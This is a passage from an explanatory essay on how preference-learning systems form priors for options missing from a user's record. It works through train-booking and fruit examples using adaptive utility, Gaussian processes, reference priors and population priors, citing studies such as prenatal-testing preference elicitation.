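The weight θ is unknown even to the person whose preferences it describes. They start with a prior for θ and update it as they learn how satisfied they are with their choices. Houlding argues that someone who accepts the usual axioms of decision theory should choose whatever has the highest utility on average, given their current beliefs about their own preferences.

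This can make it worth trying something that looks slightly worse. Suppose the day train has a utility of 0.5 to the traveller, and the night train has an even chance of turning out to be worth 0.9 or 0.05. The night train's average is 0.475, so for a single trip the day train is better. For two trips, the traveller could take the night train first and repeat it only if they liked it. That plan is worth

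½ × (0.9 + 0.9) + ½ × (0.05 + 0.5) = 1.175

compared with 1.0 for two day trains.

*Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) also describes trial aversion, a reluctance to choose options whose utility is highly uncertain. It resembles risk aversion, but the uncertainty is about the person's own reaction. A traveller shows risk aversion by avoiding a train that might be cancelled, and trial aversion by avoiding a guaranteed berth on a night train because they can't tell how well they would sleep. For a system that learns from choices, trial aversion makes a refusal harder to interpret, because the traveller may have refused the night train without expecting to dislike it.

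Adaptive utility still needs a prior. The example above assumed the values 0.9 and 0.05, and even odds between them, without evidence. Houlding and Coolen list choosing the prior among the theory's open problems, along with how to link a person's uncertain utility to data and what should count as data about utility.

### Five known fruits and a new one

In *Nonparametric Predictive Utility Inference*, Houlding and Coolen (2012) proposed a method for cases where prior information is extremely vague. The method assumes no formula for utility and no particular shape for the prior.

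One example is someone who has eaten five kinds of fruit and comes across a new one. Utilities run from 0 for the worst possible reward to 1 for the best. A fruit with a utility of 0.7 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best reward and a 30% chance of the worst. The five known fruits have utilities of 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7.

The main assumption is that the new fruit is exchangeable with the known ones. This means that, before tasting any of them, the person had no reason to expect one to be better than another. The new fruit was then equally likely to end up in any position in the ranking of all six. The method also uses an assumption by the statistician Bruce Hill, that this stays true once the person knows the utilities of the other five. The known utilities divide the scale into six intervals:

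0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.35, 0.35 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.7, and 0.7 to 1

and the new fruit has a 1/6 chance of falling in each. With n known utilities there are n + 1 intervals, each with a probability of 1/(n + 1).

The method does not specify where in an interval the new utility lies, so it gives a range for the average instead of a single number. The average is lowest if the new utility is always at the bottom of its interval, and highest if it is always at the top:

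lowest average = (0 + u₁ + … + uₙ) ÷ (n + 1)

highest average = (u₁ + … + uₙ + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

For the fruit these are 2.25 ÷ 6 = 0.375 and 3.25 ÷ 6 = 0.542. The gap between them is always 1/(n + 1), so it narrows as the person tries more things. With no experience, the range runs from 0 to 1.

Houlding and Coolen then ask what the person should choose when offered just one of the known fruits and two new ones. They compare an extreme pessimist, who assumes every unknown utility is at the bottom of its interval, with an extreme optimist, who assumes each is at the top.

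Suppose the known fruit is worth 0.4. With only one choice to make, the pessimist refuses the new fruit because he values it at only 0.375. With three choices ahead, he tries it, because a bad fruit spoils only one choice and a good one can be chosen again. He thinks the first new fruit is equally likely to be worth each amount in the first column below, and what he does next depends on the result.

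| First new fruit is worth | Best plan for the other two choices | Value of those two choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Known fruit twice | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | Second new fruit, then the best so far | 0.821 |
| 0.35 | Second new fruit, then the best so far | 0.829 |
| 0.4 | Second new fruit, then the best so far | 0.836 |
| 0.5 | First new fruit again, twice | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | First new fruit again, twice | 1.400 |

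In the second row, there are now six known utilities and seven intervals, whose lower ends are 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The second new fruit is worth the average of these to the pessimist, which is 0.364. For the last choice, the person eats the best fruit so far, which is worth 0.4 in five of the seven cases, 0.5 in one and 0.7 in one, or 0.457 on average. The two choices are worth 0.821 in total, slightly more than eating the known fruit twice.

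The last column averages 0.948. Adding 0.375 for the first new fruit gives 1.323, more than the 1.2 from eating the known fruit three times. If the known fruit on offer is worth 0.5, the pessimist doesn't try a new one even with three choices ahead, but the optimist does. If it is worth 0.7, neither tries a new one.

The first tasting also changes what the person expects of the second new fruit. The lowest average for the second rises from 0.375 to 0.421 if the first is worth 0.7, and falls to 0.321 if the first is worth nothing. This is why the pessimist gives up on new fruit after a worthless one but not after a mediocre one.

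### Where the fruit method can fail

The method partly solves the problem of scale. The new fruit has a 3 in 6 chance of beating the one worth 0.4, and this stays the same if we square every utility or take its logarithm, because neither changes the order of the fruits. But averages depend on the scale, and so do decisions that rely on them.

They also depend on where the scale ends. Houlding and Coolen themselves question the scale's limits, since a new outcome could be far better or far worse than anything experienced so far. Suppose the new fruit could make the person seriously ill, an outcome as far below the old zero as the best reward is above it. The lowest possible utility is now −1, and the lowest average for the new fruit drops from 0.375 to (−1 + 2.25) ÷ 6 = 0.208. With three choices ahead, trying it is worth 1.142 to the pessimist, less than the 1.2 from the known fruit. The pessimist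 therefore refuses it, although the five known fruits and the six probabilities have not changed.

Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a method meant for near-ignorance. It can fail when the person knows anything relevant about the new fruit, such as its smell or price. It can also fail because people mostly try things they expect to like, so their recorded utilities may be higher than those of options someone else picks for them.

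Someone also has to decide which outcomes are comparable. Say the traveller gives five day trains utilities of 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, and five nights in unfamiliar beds utilities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. The night train's average utility is between 0.5 and 0.67 if it is exchangeable with the day trains, but between 0.17 and 0.33 if it is exchangeable with the unfamiliar beds. Houlding and Coolen mention that an analyst could assume exchangeability only within groups of outcomes, but the analyst would still have to choose a group for the night train.

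The method is most useful when the new option is of a familiar kind, such as a new brand of coffee for someone who has tried twenty. A traveller spending a first night on a train has no obvious set of comparable experiences, and with no experience the method gives a range of 0 to 1.

### Preferences learned from counts

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience about how brains and artificial agents choose actions, represents preferences as probabilities over outcomes, called "prior preferences". An agent favours actions that it expects to lead to outcomes to which it has assigned higher probabilities. These probabilities express what the agent itself wants, unlike the booking assistant's prior, which is a belief about what the traveller wants.

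Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) explain in *Active inference* that the logarithm of an outcome's probability serves as its utility. They tested agents on a three-by-three grid representing a frozen lake, with a frisbee to reach and a hole to avoid. They gave the frisbee a log-preference of 4 and the hole −4, which makes the frisbee e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as the hole.

Usually a designer sets these numbers in advance. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, point out that it is unclear how to do this, and that the problem is the same as designing rewards in reinforcement learning. They instead learned the preferences from an expert's demonstrations. According to Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, researchers had hardly studied how to specify the preferences or what difference the choice makes.

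An agent can also learn its preferences by counting how often it encounters each outcome. Each outcome starts with a small count, so that none has a probability of zero. The log-preference for an outcome is then

ln[(starting count + times seen) ÷ (total of starting counts + total observations)]

Suppose there are 10 possible outcomes and the agent has made 90 observations. One outcome came up 45 times and another never did.

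| | Each starting count is 1 | Each starting count is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen 45 times | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Never seen | −4.6 | −9.1 |

The familiar outcome scores almost the same in both columns, but the unseen one is about 90 times less probable in the second. The difference is larger if the agent averages the logarithm instead of taking the logarithm of the average. The unseen outcome then scores −5.2 for a starting count of 1 and about −105 for 0.01. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) gives formulas for both methods. A designer might choose the starting count for technical convenience without realising that it determines how strongly the agent avoids anything unfamiliar.

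Counting also treats what happened to the agent as evidence of what it wants. An assistant that learned this way from 40 day trains would conclude that the traveller dislikes night trains, even if no night train had ever run. Sajid and colleagues found a more extreme case on the frozen lake. Their agents started with a count of 1 for every outcome and no preference between the frisbee and the hole. Some fell into the hole early on, couldn't get out, and learned to prefer it because they kept observing themselves there. In another set of runs, where the agents also had to learn the lake's layout, they were heading straight for the hole after five trials.

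Sajid and colleagues count this as success by the standards of active inference because the agents settled into consistent behaviour, but they accept that it is undesirable when a designer has a particular goal in mind. It would be a serious fault in a system that acts on someone else's behalf.

Some features of active inference counteract the avoidance of unfamiliar outcomes. Agents get credit for actions that reduce their uncertainty, which leads them to explore the whole lake before they have learned any preferences. Torresan and colleagues found a further effect in agents with fixed preferences. The agents scored each route by how far its expected destinations differed from the preferred ones. If an agent's preferences put 92% on the goal square and 1% on each of the other eight, a route that is certain to end on a particular wrong square gets a penalty of 4.6, while a route that is equally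 likely to end on any of the nine squares gets only 1.9. In their experiment, agents without intermediate goals sometimes rated rarely tried routes that missed the goal above routes that reached it. The same agent can therefore avoid unfamiliar outcomes and still favour unfamiliar routes, depending on how its designer set the numbers.

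## How do assumptions about structure carry preferences to new cases?

A night train is new to the traveller's record, but it has a price, a journey time and a departure time, like the trains already there. The booking assistant can apply the traveller's past preferences about those features to the night train if it makes assumptions about how the features combine. Four assumptions are common: each feature adds to utility independently of the others, more of a good thing is better, each further unit adds less than the one before, and similar options have similar utilities. Each assumption restricts the prior by giving little or no probability to utility functions that violate it.

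### Features that add up

An additive utility function scores each feature separately and sums the scores:

u(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

An additive prior lets the assistant predict preferences for new combinations of familiar features. Suppose the record shows that the traveller values a start before seven in the morning at −£8 and a change of trains at −£6. The assistant would then predict that an early train with a change is £14 worse than a train with neither.

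We can see how much an additive prior assumes by adding to the formula a term g that applies only when a train has both drawbacks. We give g a bell-curve prior centred on zero. No train in the record has both drawbacks, so the record leaves this prior unchanged, as it does the prior for the value of sleeping aboard. An additive prior is equivalent to setting g's standard deviation to exactly zero.

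Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, use a less strict assumption. They work out a correlation for each feature and multiply the correlations together, so two options have closely related utilities only if they are similar on every feature. Suppose that a train with neither drawback scores zero, that the prior for every train is centred on zero with a standard deviation of £10, and that changing one feature leaves a correlation of 0.6. The prediction for the early train with a change is then

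0.6 × (−8) + 0.6 × (−6) = −£8.40

with a standard deviation of £6.40. The assistant now expects the two drawbacks together to be hardly worse than the early start alone, because the prior pulls an unfamiliar combination back towards zero. As the correlation rises towards 1, the prediction approaches the additive −£14 and the uncertainty disappears.

Lahaie's simulations in *Kernel Methods for Revealed Preference Analysis* indicate that assuming additivity can make predictions about new cases less accurate. Simulated buyers chose among 200 bundles made up from 20 goods. After 50 purchases, Lahaie's program ranked the bundles the buyer had never bought, and he measured the correlation between this ranking and the true one, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In one type of market, a purely additive utility function scored 0.48, and a function with extra terms for combinations of up to five goods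 scored 0.63. In another type, the scores were 0.81 and 0.91. In the hardest, they were only 0.11 and 0.24, even though the richer function scored 0.81 there on bundles the buyer had bought.

Additivity doesn't fill the other gaps in a record. It doesn't determine the shape of f₁ beyond the recorded values, or the score of a feature that never varied.

### More is better, by less each time

A monotone prior gives zero probability to any utility function that falls when a desirable feature improves. It can settle some comparisons far outside the record. A train that is both cheaper and faster than any the traveller has seen must be at least as good as all of them, if the trains are otherwise alike. But the prior doesn't settle trade-offs. It implies that a ten-hour day journey is no better than a seven-hour one at the same price, but doesn't limit how much worse it could be. Using the prior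 also requires knowing which direction is better for each feature, and the assistant doesn't know whether sleeping aboard makes a journey better or worse for the traveller.

Diminishing returns also limit how much a further gain can be worth. Suppose the traveller would pay £20 to save one hour and another £15 to save a second. If returns diminish, a third hour is worth at most £15, and if more is better, it is worth at least nothing. Saving three hours is therefore worth between £35 and £50. By the same reasoning, saving ten hours is worth between £35 and £155, so the range widens quickly as cases get further from the record.

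The assumption can also be wrong in a new situation. If free time has diminishing returns, each extra hour of travel is at least as bad for the traveller as the last. Suppose a traveller would pay £18 to avoid the seventh hour of a daytime journey. A ten-hour journey must then be at least £54 worse than a seven-hour one. This is plausible for someone sitting upright all day, but a passenger who falls asleep in the eighth hour may barely notice the ninth and tenth.

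Lahaie cites a result by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that a learner who assumes only monotone utility and diminishing returns can't generalise reliably from any finite number of purchases, because too many utility functions remain possible. His methods therefore add a prior that favours functions with small coefficients.

### Projecting a trend or returning to the mean

Smoothness means that options with similar features have similar utilities. The usual way to write this as a prior is a Gaussian process, a prior over whole functions that is set by a mean and by how strongly the utilities of any two options are correlated. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give a typical formula for the correlation, called the squared-exponential kernel:

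correlation = exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between two options and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the similarity fades. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

A Gaussian process extrapolates very differently from a straight line. Take a linear model first, in which utility is a weight times x, and the prior for the weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The system observes a utility of 1 at x = 1, with noise of variance 0.1. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, adds up across the prior and the observation:

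precision of the weight = 1 + 1 ÷ 0.1 = 11

average weight = (1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 11 = 0.91

The standard deviation of the weight is √(1 ÷ 11), or 0.30. At x = 5 the mean and standard deviation are both multiplied by five, so the model predicts a utility of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

Now take a Gaussian process with mean 0, variance 1 and a length-scale of 2, which observes a utility of exactly 1 at x = 1. With a single exact observation, the general formulas reduce to

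predicted mean = prior mean + correlation × (observed value − prior mean)

predicted variance = prior variance × (1 − correlation²)

The point x = 5 is two length-scales from the observation, so the predicted mean is 0.14 and the variance is 0.98.

| x | Linear model: mean | Linear model: standard deviation | Gaussian process: mean | Gaussian process: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
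| 3 | 2.73 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 1.51 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 8.18 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The linear model extends the trend. Its uncertainty grows with distance, but only in proportion to its prediction, so it gives a negative utility a chance of about 1 in 800 whether x is 1 or 9. The Gaussian process returns to its starting mean with almost all of its starting uncertainty, and at x = 5 it gives a negative utility a chance of about 45%.

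The linear model and the Gaussian process also respond differently to repeated observations. If the system observes a utility of 1 at x = 1 forty times, the linear model's standard deviation at x = 5 falls from 1.5 to 0.25. The Gaussian process's predictions there don't change, because repeating an exact observation adds no information.

Either model can extrapolate badly. If x is the number of hours saved, the Gaussian process predicts that saving five hours is worth less than saving one, which contradicts "more is better". Its standard deviation also never exceeds the 1.0 that the analyst chose at the start, however strange the new option, so it gives a utility of −10 almost no probability. The linear model seems reasonable for price, since an extra £10 probably matters about as much at £90 as at £70. It is much less convincing for the hours of a journey that runs into the night.

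An analyst can combine a trend with a Gaussian process by using the trend as the process's mean, as Gu and colleagues do. Where there are no nearby data, predictions then return to the trend line instead of to zero. *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* (2024) illustrates the same effect in physics, with predictions returning to whatever prior mean the analyst supplied.

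### Learning from pairwise choices

These examples assume that the system observes utilities as numbers. The booking assistant observes only which of two trains the traveller took. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain how to learn from such choices. For a traveller who sometimes makes mistakes, the likelihood of taking train a over train b is

Φ((u(a) − u(b)) ÷ σ)

where σ sets how often mistakes happen. Φ turns the gap between the utilities into a probability, which is one half when the trains are equally good and close to 1 when a is far better.

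In one example, Alice compares pairs of home temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees. Her utility has three separate peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing, so neither a straight line nor diminishing returns would describe it. After 19 comparisons, none of which includes 18 degrees, the model can't predict whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40 comparisons, it assigns a probability close to 1 that she does, although she has never compared those two. The model can predict this because 18 degrees lies between temperatures that she has compared.

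An option far from everything in the record is a different matter. The formula uses only differences in utility, so any constant prior mean m cancels:

u(a) − u(b) = (m + z(a)) − (m + z(b)) = z(a) − z(b)

where z is an option's departure from the mean. Raising or lowering the starting utility of every option equally has no effect on any prediction.

Suppose the only recorded choice is of a over b, and that a, b and a new option are so different from one another that their utilities are uncorrelated. A Gaussian process with a constant mean treats the three options as exchangeable. The new option is therefore equally likely to rank above both a and b, between them or below both, as in Houlding and Coolen's fruit method. This gives it a 1 in 3 chance of ranking above a and a 2 in 3 chance of ranking above b. If a had ranked first among ten such options, the new one would have a 1 in 11 chance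 of ranking above it.

The more alike the recorded options are, the less we can infer from their ranking about a remote option. A remote option has a 33% chance of beating the winner of a and b if their utilities are uncorrelated, but a 45% chance if the correlation is 0.9, as it might be for two day trains. Between two remote options, the predicted chance is always 50%.

Ranking an option unlike any in the record below past winners seems suitably careful, but ranking it above past losers can be a mistake, because an option can lose every comparison and still be good. The traveller's slow day trains often lost to faster ones, so an assistant with this prior could rank an overnight coach above them only because the traveller has never turned one down.

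### What should the prior mean be?

The prior mean matters a great deal when the traveller gives ratings. Suppose the traveller has rated day trains between 40 and 80 out of 100, with an average of 65. For a train unlike any of these, a Gaussian process predicts roughly its prior mean. The prediction is therefore about 0 if the analyst leaves the mean at zero, 65 if the analyst sets it to the average rating, 40 if to the lowest and 80 if to the highest.

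Many researchers set the prior mean to zero without much argument. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) does so "for convenience". Lahaie argues that only relative utilities matter, so a mean of zero everywhere describes someone who is indifferent between all options, which he considers a natural starting point when nothing else is known. This argument works for choices, because adding the same constant to every option's utility doesn't change which one is preferred, but not for ratings out of 100, where zero is the worst possible score.

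The system can also start by expecting an unfamiliar option to be about as good as what the person has now. The closest common practice is to start from the average of the values observed so far. *What do you Mean?* (De Ath, Fieldsend and Everson, 2020) reports that standard software does this automatically when it rescales the data, usually without discussion of whether it is the best choice.

De Ath and colleagues make a case for a deliberately low mean. They compared eight kinds of prior mean in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to search for the best design when each test is expensive. On ten artificial problems, setting the mean to the worst value seen so far was consistently the best choice once the design had five or more adjustable features. This made unexplored designs look poor, so the search concentrated on improving good ones. Two real-world problems produced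 no clear winner. The study measured how quickly a search finds a good design, so it supports pessimism about unfamiliar trains only by analogy.

The mean can also express the idea that more is better. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) tried a mean that rises linearly with every desirable feature and weights them all equally. With simulated users who cared about five features, this helped the system find good options within the first few questions. But a system that kept the linear mean throughout eventually did worse than one that started with a mean of zero, because the equal weights were only a guess.

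They also tried adding imaginary comparisons, in which every option loses to one that is best on all features and beats one that is worst on all of them. These caused no such harm later on. Combining them with a linear mean that the system dropped after five questions worked best. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) describes a more direct method, which constrains the slope of the utility function so that utility can't fall as a feature improves, but warns that such a flexible model may need more observations.

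Dropping a rough prior mean makes sense when the user's answers can replace it. An uncovered situation has no such answers, so dropping the linear mean just replaces it with a different prior mean.

In a model of choices, a prior mean can favour or penalise unfamiliar options only if it differs between them and familiar ones. In the booking assistant's formula, the prior mean of c (the value of sleeping aboard) does this. Centring c on £0 is neutral only about sleeping aboard. Assistant A did so and still expected the night train to be £64 worse than the day train, because the formula counted the four extra hours against it. A Gaussian process that treats the night train as unrelated to day trains is neutral about the whole train, and would give it between a 1 in 3 and an even chance against a single past winner.

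### Setting smoothness from the answers

The length-scale matters as much as the mean because it determines how far the influence of the recorded cases extends. The standard method, which Benavoli and Azzimonti use, is to pick the length-scale that maximises the marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the recorded answers, averaged over all the functions that the prior allows. A very short length-scale spreads the prior probability over functions that fluctuate rapidly, few of which match the answers. A very long one allows only almost flat functions, which may not match the answers at all.

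People will answer only so many questions, and with few answers this method can be unreliable. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian explain in *GaSPing for Utility* (2020) that maximum likelihood becomes unstable with so little data and can lead to large errors. They instead use a reference prior, which comes from the structure of the model and the questions asked rather than from beliefs about the person:

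prior ∝ √|I(γ)| ÷ σ²

Here γ stands for the length-scales, one for each feature, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian process. I(γ) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much information to expect from the answers about the variance and the length-scales, and |I(γ)| is its determinant. The method averages over the unknown variance and coefficients of the mean, then picks the length-scales with the highest posterior probability.

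Gu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people with known utility functions for amounts between $0 and $100,000. They gave the method the utilities of a few amounts, and it estimated those of 1,001 others spread evenly over the same range. They deliberately gave the Gaussian process a mean of the wrong shape. In one case, with seven known amounts between the two ends of the range, its average squared error was about 34 times smaller than the error from joining the points with straight lines, and 2,000 times smaller than the error from fitting an exponential curve, which was also the wrong shape.

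The wrong prior mean did matter when there were few answers. In another case, with only four known amounts, the Gaussian process had about four times the error of straight lines. With seven, it had about 1/500 of their error. A few more answers can therefore correct a poor prior mean inside the observed range.

The Gaussian process also did well at detecting attitudes to risk. Given 15 noisy answers from simulated people whose returns diminished throughout, the straight-line method usually classified the pattern as mixed. The Gaussian process usually found diminishing returns almost everywhere, even though they were not built into it.

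Results with real people were more modest. Gu and colleagues took 48 people's answers to questions about gambles and repeatedly hid some of each person's answers at random. For losses, the Gaussian process had a squared error about 8% lower than straight lines and 41% lower than a power function, a standard formula in the field.

Gu and colleagues also predicted the average ratings that 22 students gave to university courses, based on interest, teaching quality and expected grades. The Gaussian process had less than a third of the error of the best competing method. That method already allowed for interactions between features, so the result isn't evidence against additivity. Gu and colleagues attribute its errors to its fixed curve for each feature. The test covered only 13 courses, and they call for further experiments with more features.

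### Smoothness beyond the observed range

These tests measure how well the method fills in values between known points. The simulated amounts all lay between two endpoints with known utilities, and most of the gambling answers hidden from the method lay between answers it could use. A good score on these tests doesn't establish that the same length-scale applies beyond the known points.

The marginal likelihood can't establish it either, because it depends only on the correlations between options in the record. Suppose a length-scale of four hours fits the traveller's opinions of journeys lasting three to seven hours. A second prior could have the same length-scale up to seven hours and a much shorter one beyond that, because people start to want a bed. Both priors fit the record equally well, like those of Assistants A and B.

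But they make different predictions about a ten-hour journey. If the assistant has only a seven-hour journey to judge from, a length-scale of four hours gives a correlation of 0.75 between the two journeys and reduces the standard deviation for the ten-hour journey to 66% of its starting value. If the length-scale after the seventh hour is really one hour, the correlation is 0.01 and the standard deviation should stay at almost 100%. An assistant that assumed four hours would be too confident, and its good fit to the record would not reveal the problem.

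The record can't determine the length-scale of a feature that never varied. A kernel with a separate length-scale for each feature measures how far apart two options are on each one. All the day trains have a 0 for "sleeps aboard", so the distance between them on that feature is zero and its length-scale has no effect on the calculation. A night train has a 1, so the length-scale matters when comparing it with a day train. If the length-scale is 0.5, a day train and an otherwise identical night train have a correlation of 0.14, and opinions about day trains hardly carry over. If it is 2, the correlation is 0.88 and they largely carry over.

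The reference prior can't set the length-scale of a feature that never varied. The answers contain no information about that length-scale, so the Fisher information matrix has a row of zeros. Its determinant, and therefore the prior, is zero for every possible setting of the length-scales. The analyst has to choose how similar day and night trains are, or estimate it from other people's choices.

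## What can stand in for the missing decisions?

The booking assistant has never seen this traveller choose a bed on a train, but it may have other evidence: the choices other passengers have made about sleeping on trains, the company's written description of a good booking, and signs in the traveller's surroundings of what people have taken trouble to keep as it is. A prior based on any of these has some evidence behind it, unlike a bell curve that an analyst centred on £0 for convenience. In each case, though, the evidence may reflect someone else's preferences.

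### Other people's preferences

A population prior is a prior estimated from other people's preferences. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013; first presented in 2000) shows how to learn one from a database of utility functions collected in interviews.

They assume that the population consists of several types of people. Within each type, a person's utility is a sum of components that each depend on a few features. The sizes of these components follow a joint bell curve with its own averages and correlations. The prior is then a mixture of Gaussians:

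p(components) = share of type 1 × N(μ₁, Σ₁) + share of type 2 × N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

N is the bell curve, μ holds a type's average for each component, and Σ holds how much the components vary within the type and which ones rise and fall together. An algorithm can fit these values without anyone labeling the people in the database by type. It estimates which type each person probably belongs to, uses those estimates to update each type's averages and correlations, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

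When a new person answers a question about one outcome, the answer updates the estimates for the other outcomes in two ways. It changes the probability that the person belongs to each type, and within each type it shifts every component correlated with the answer.

Suppose a railway's survey finds that 70% of passengers sleep easily on trains and 30% are light sleepers. On average, easy sleepers would pay £4 for a quiet carriage by day and value sleeping aboard (c) at £80, while light sleepers would pay £12 for quiet and value sleeping aboard at £10. Within each group, the standard deviation is £4 for quiet and £20 for c. Before the assistant knows anything about our traveller, it expects c to be 0.7 × £80 + 0.3 × £10 = £59.

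Now suppose the traveller's choices of day trains show that quiet is worth £10 to them. That value is half a standard deviation from the light sleepers' average and one and a half standard deviations from the easy sleepers', so it is about 2.7 times as probable for a light sleeper as for an easy sleeper. The chance that the traveller is a light sleeper rises from 30% to 54%, and the average c falls from £59 to £42.

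If quiet and c also have a correlation of −0.5 within each type, the average c for each type becomes

type's average c − 0.5 × (20 ÷ 4) × (£10 − type's average for quiet)

which is £15 for light sleepers and £65 for easy sleepers, or £38 overall. Day trains have again taught the assistant something about night trains, as they did when it simply assumed a link between c and the value of an hour. This time the link rests on the choices of people who have faced both, and those choices could have shown it to be wrong.

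A bigger survey would not remove the uncertainty about this traveller. If c has a standard deviation of £20 within a type, then after a survey of n passengers of that type the standard deviation for a new one is

£20 × √(1 + 1/n)

This is £22.36 for four passengers and £20.20 for fifty. Getting it below £20 requires evidence about the traveller, however many passengers there are.

### Two studies of prenatal testing

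Chajewska and Koller tried their method on decisions about prenatal tests, which diagnose chromosomal conditions such as Down's syndrome. Both tests available at the time increased the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling was riskier than amniocentesis, but it was more accurate and could be done earlier in pregnancy. The best choice depends on how a woman feels about each possible outcome, yet doctors had often applied one utility function to everybody and so recommended a test to all women over 35.

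The outcomes combine five features: the type of test, the condition of the fetus, whether and how the pregnancy ended early, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she could have a later pregnancy. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes, or 66 after simplifying and removing very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about 10 outcomes an hour, so few women would complete an interview that covered them all.

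The data came from an earlier study of 70 women at a clinic in San Francisco. Chajewska and Koller used the 51 who completed an interview about 22 outcomes and treated their utilities for the other outcomes as missing. The best-fitting models divided the women into three types, which combined the features in different ways.

This is weak evidence that three types of women exist, and Chajewska and Koller accept that 51 women are too few to reveal the true structure. They also tested the algorithm on artificial populations with two types. Given 10 to 100 people, it always found the same pair of structures, whatever the true ones were. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get the structures right or nearly right. The prior also depends on the interview method. Asking women to choose between gambles is known to produce very different utilities from asking them to mark a point on a scale, so they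 built a separate model for each method.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses a population prior to shorten the interview about a woman's preferences. In each question, she chooses between a particular outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The program picks the question with the highest value of information, which is the expected gain in decision quality from learning the answer. After each answer, it updates its beliefs about her preferences, and it stops when the expected loss falls below a threshold. The loss is the difference in utility for her between the best plan and the recommended one, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

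They tested the program by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 51 women into five groups, estimated the prior from four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test group. The chance of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so they ran the cross-validation separately for each age. The ranges below cover the different ages.

| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
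|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The program's predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than stop too soon. The questions were also fairly easy, because most were far from the point where the woman would find it hard to choose. But although the average loss was low, a woman who gets a recommendation with a loss of 0.28 gives up more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best.

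The database was too small to show how women's utilities for different outcomes are correlated, so Chajewska and colleagues reported results for a single Gaussian without correlations instead of a mixture. The short interviews therefore aren't evidence that the program had learned those correlations. A few questions can still be enough, because many outcomes are too improbable to affect the decision.

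Cross-validation also doesn't test how the program would treat a woman unlike the sample. Every woman in the test groups came from the same clinic as the women whose answers were used to build the prior, had attended a counselling session about testing, and had finished a long interview. If nearly all the women in the sample gave an outcome the same utility, the program will estimate that asking about it adds little information, so it may never ask a woman who feels differently the question that would reveal her view.

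Chajewska and Koller suggest using the prior to spot people with unusual answers and asking them more questions, in case they made a mistake. They also suggest smoothing everyone's answers towards the trends in the population. Both make sense when an odd answer comes from fatigue, but smoothing a sincere answer replaces part of that person's preference with other people's.

When a railway introduces a completely new kind of sleeping car, the population has no experience of it either. Cross-validation cannot test a prediction about an outcome that is missing from everyone's data, because there are no answers to compare it with. The predicted utility then comes entirely from assumptions about how the features combine.

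Even a large survey of night-train passengers could mislead the assistant about someone who has never taken a night train. Chajewska and Koller cite a finding that people who have experienced an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. The passengers also chose to travel by night, so they probably liked the idea more than most people do.

### Learning from several people's behaviour

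In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) extend the population prior to sequences of actions. They assume that each person or task has its own reward function, and that all the reward functions come from one unknown distribution. They put a prior on that distribution and learn it together with the individual rewards. A simpler approach, called empirical Bayes, picks the population distribution that fits best and treats it as correct. With only a few people to learn from, this ignores the uncertainty about the population.

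The method was tested in simulation on 20 tasks whose rewards came from a common distribution, with demonstrations of 50 steps each. A model that assumed one shared reward function could produce better behaviour than the demonstrator's. A model that let the rewards differ did better still, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. The shared-reward model slowly got worse as demonstrations were added, because it treated differences between goals as evidence about a single goal.

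So pooling data from people who want different things can make predictions worse, even though it adds data. But every new task in the simulation came from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and nobody can guarantee that for a real traveller.

### Reward models and atypical users

Developers of AI assistants face the same problem on a larger scale. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task can involve preferences that even a long user history doesn't cover. For example, someone's past questions about cooking may not reveal how much technical detail they want about back pain.

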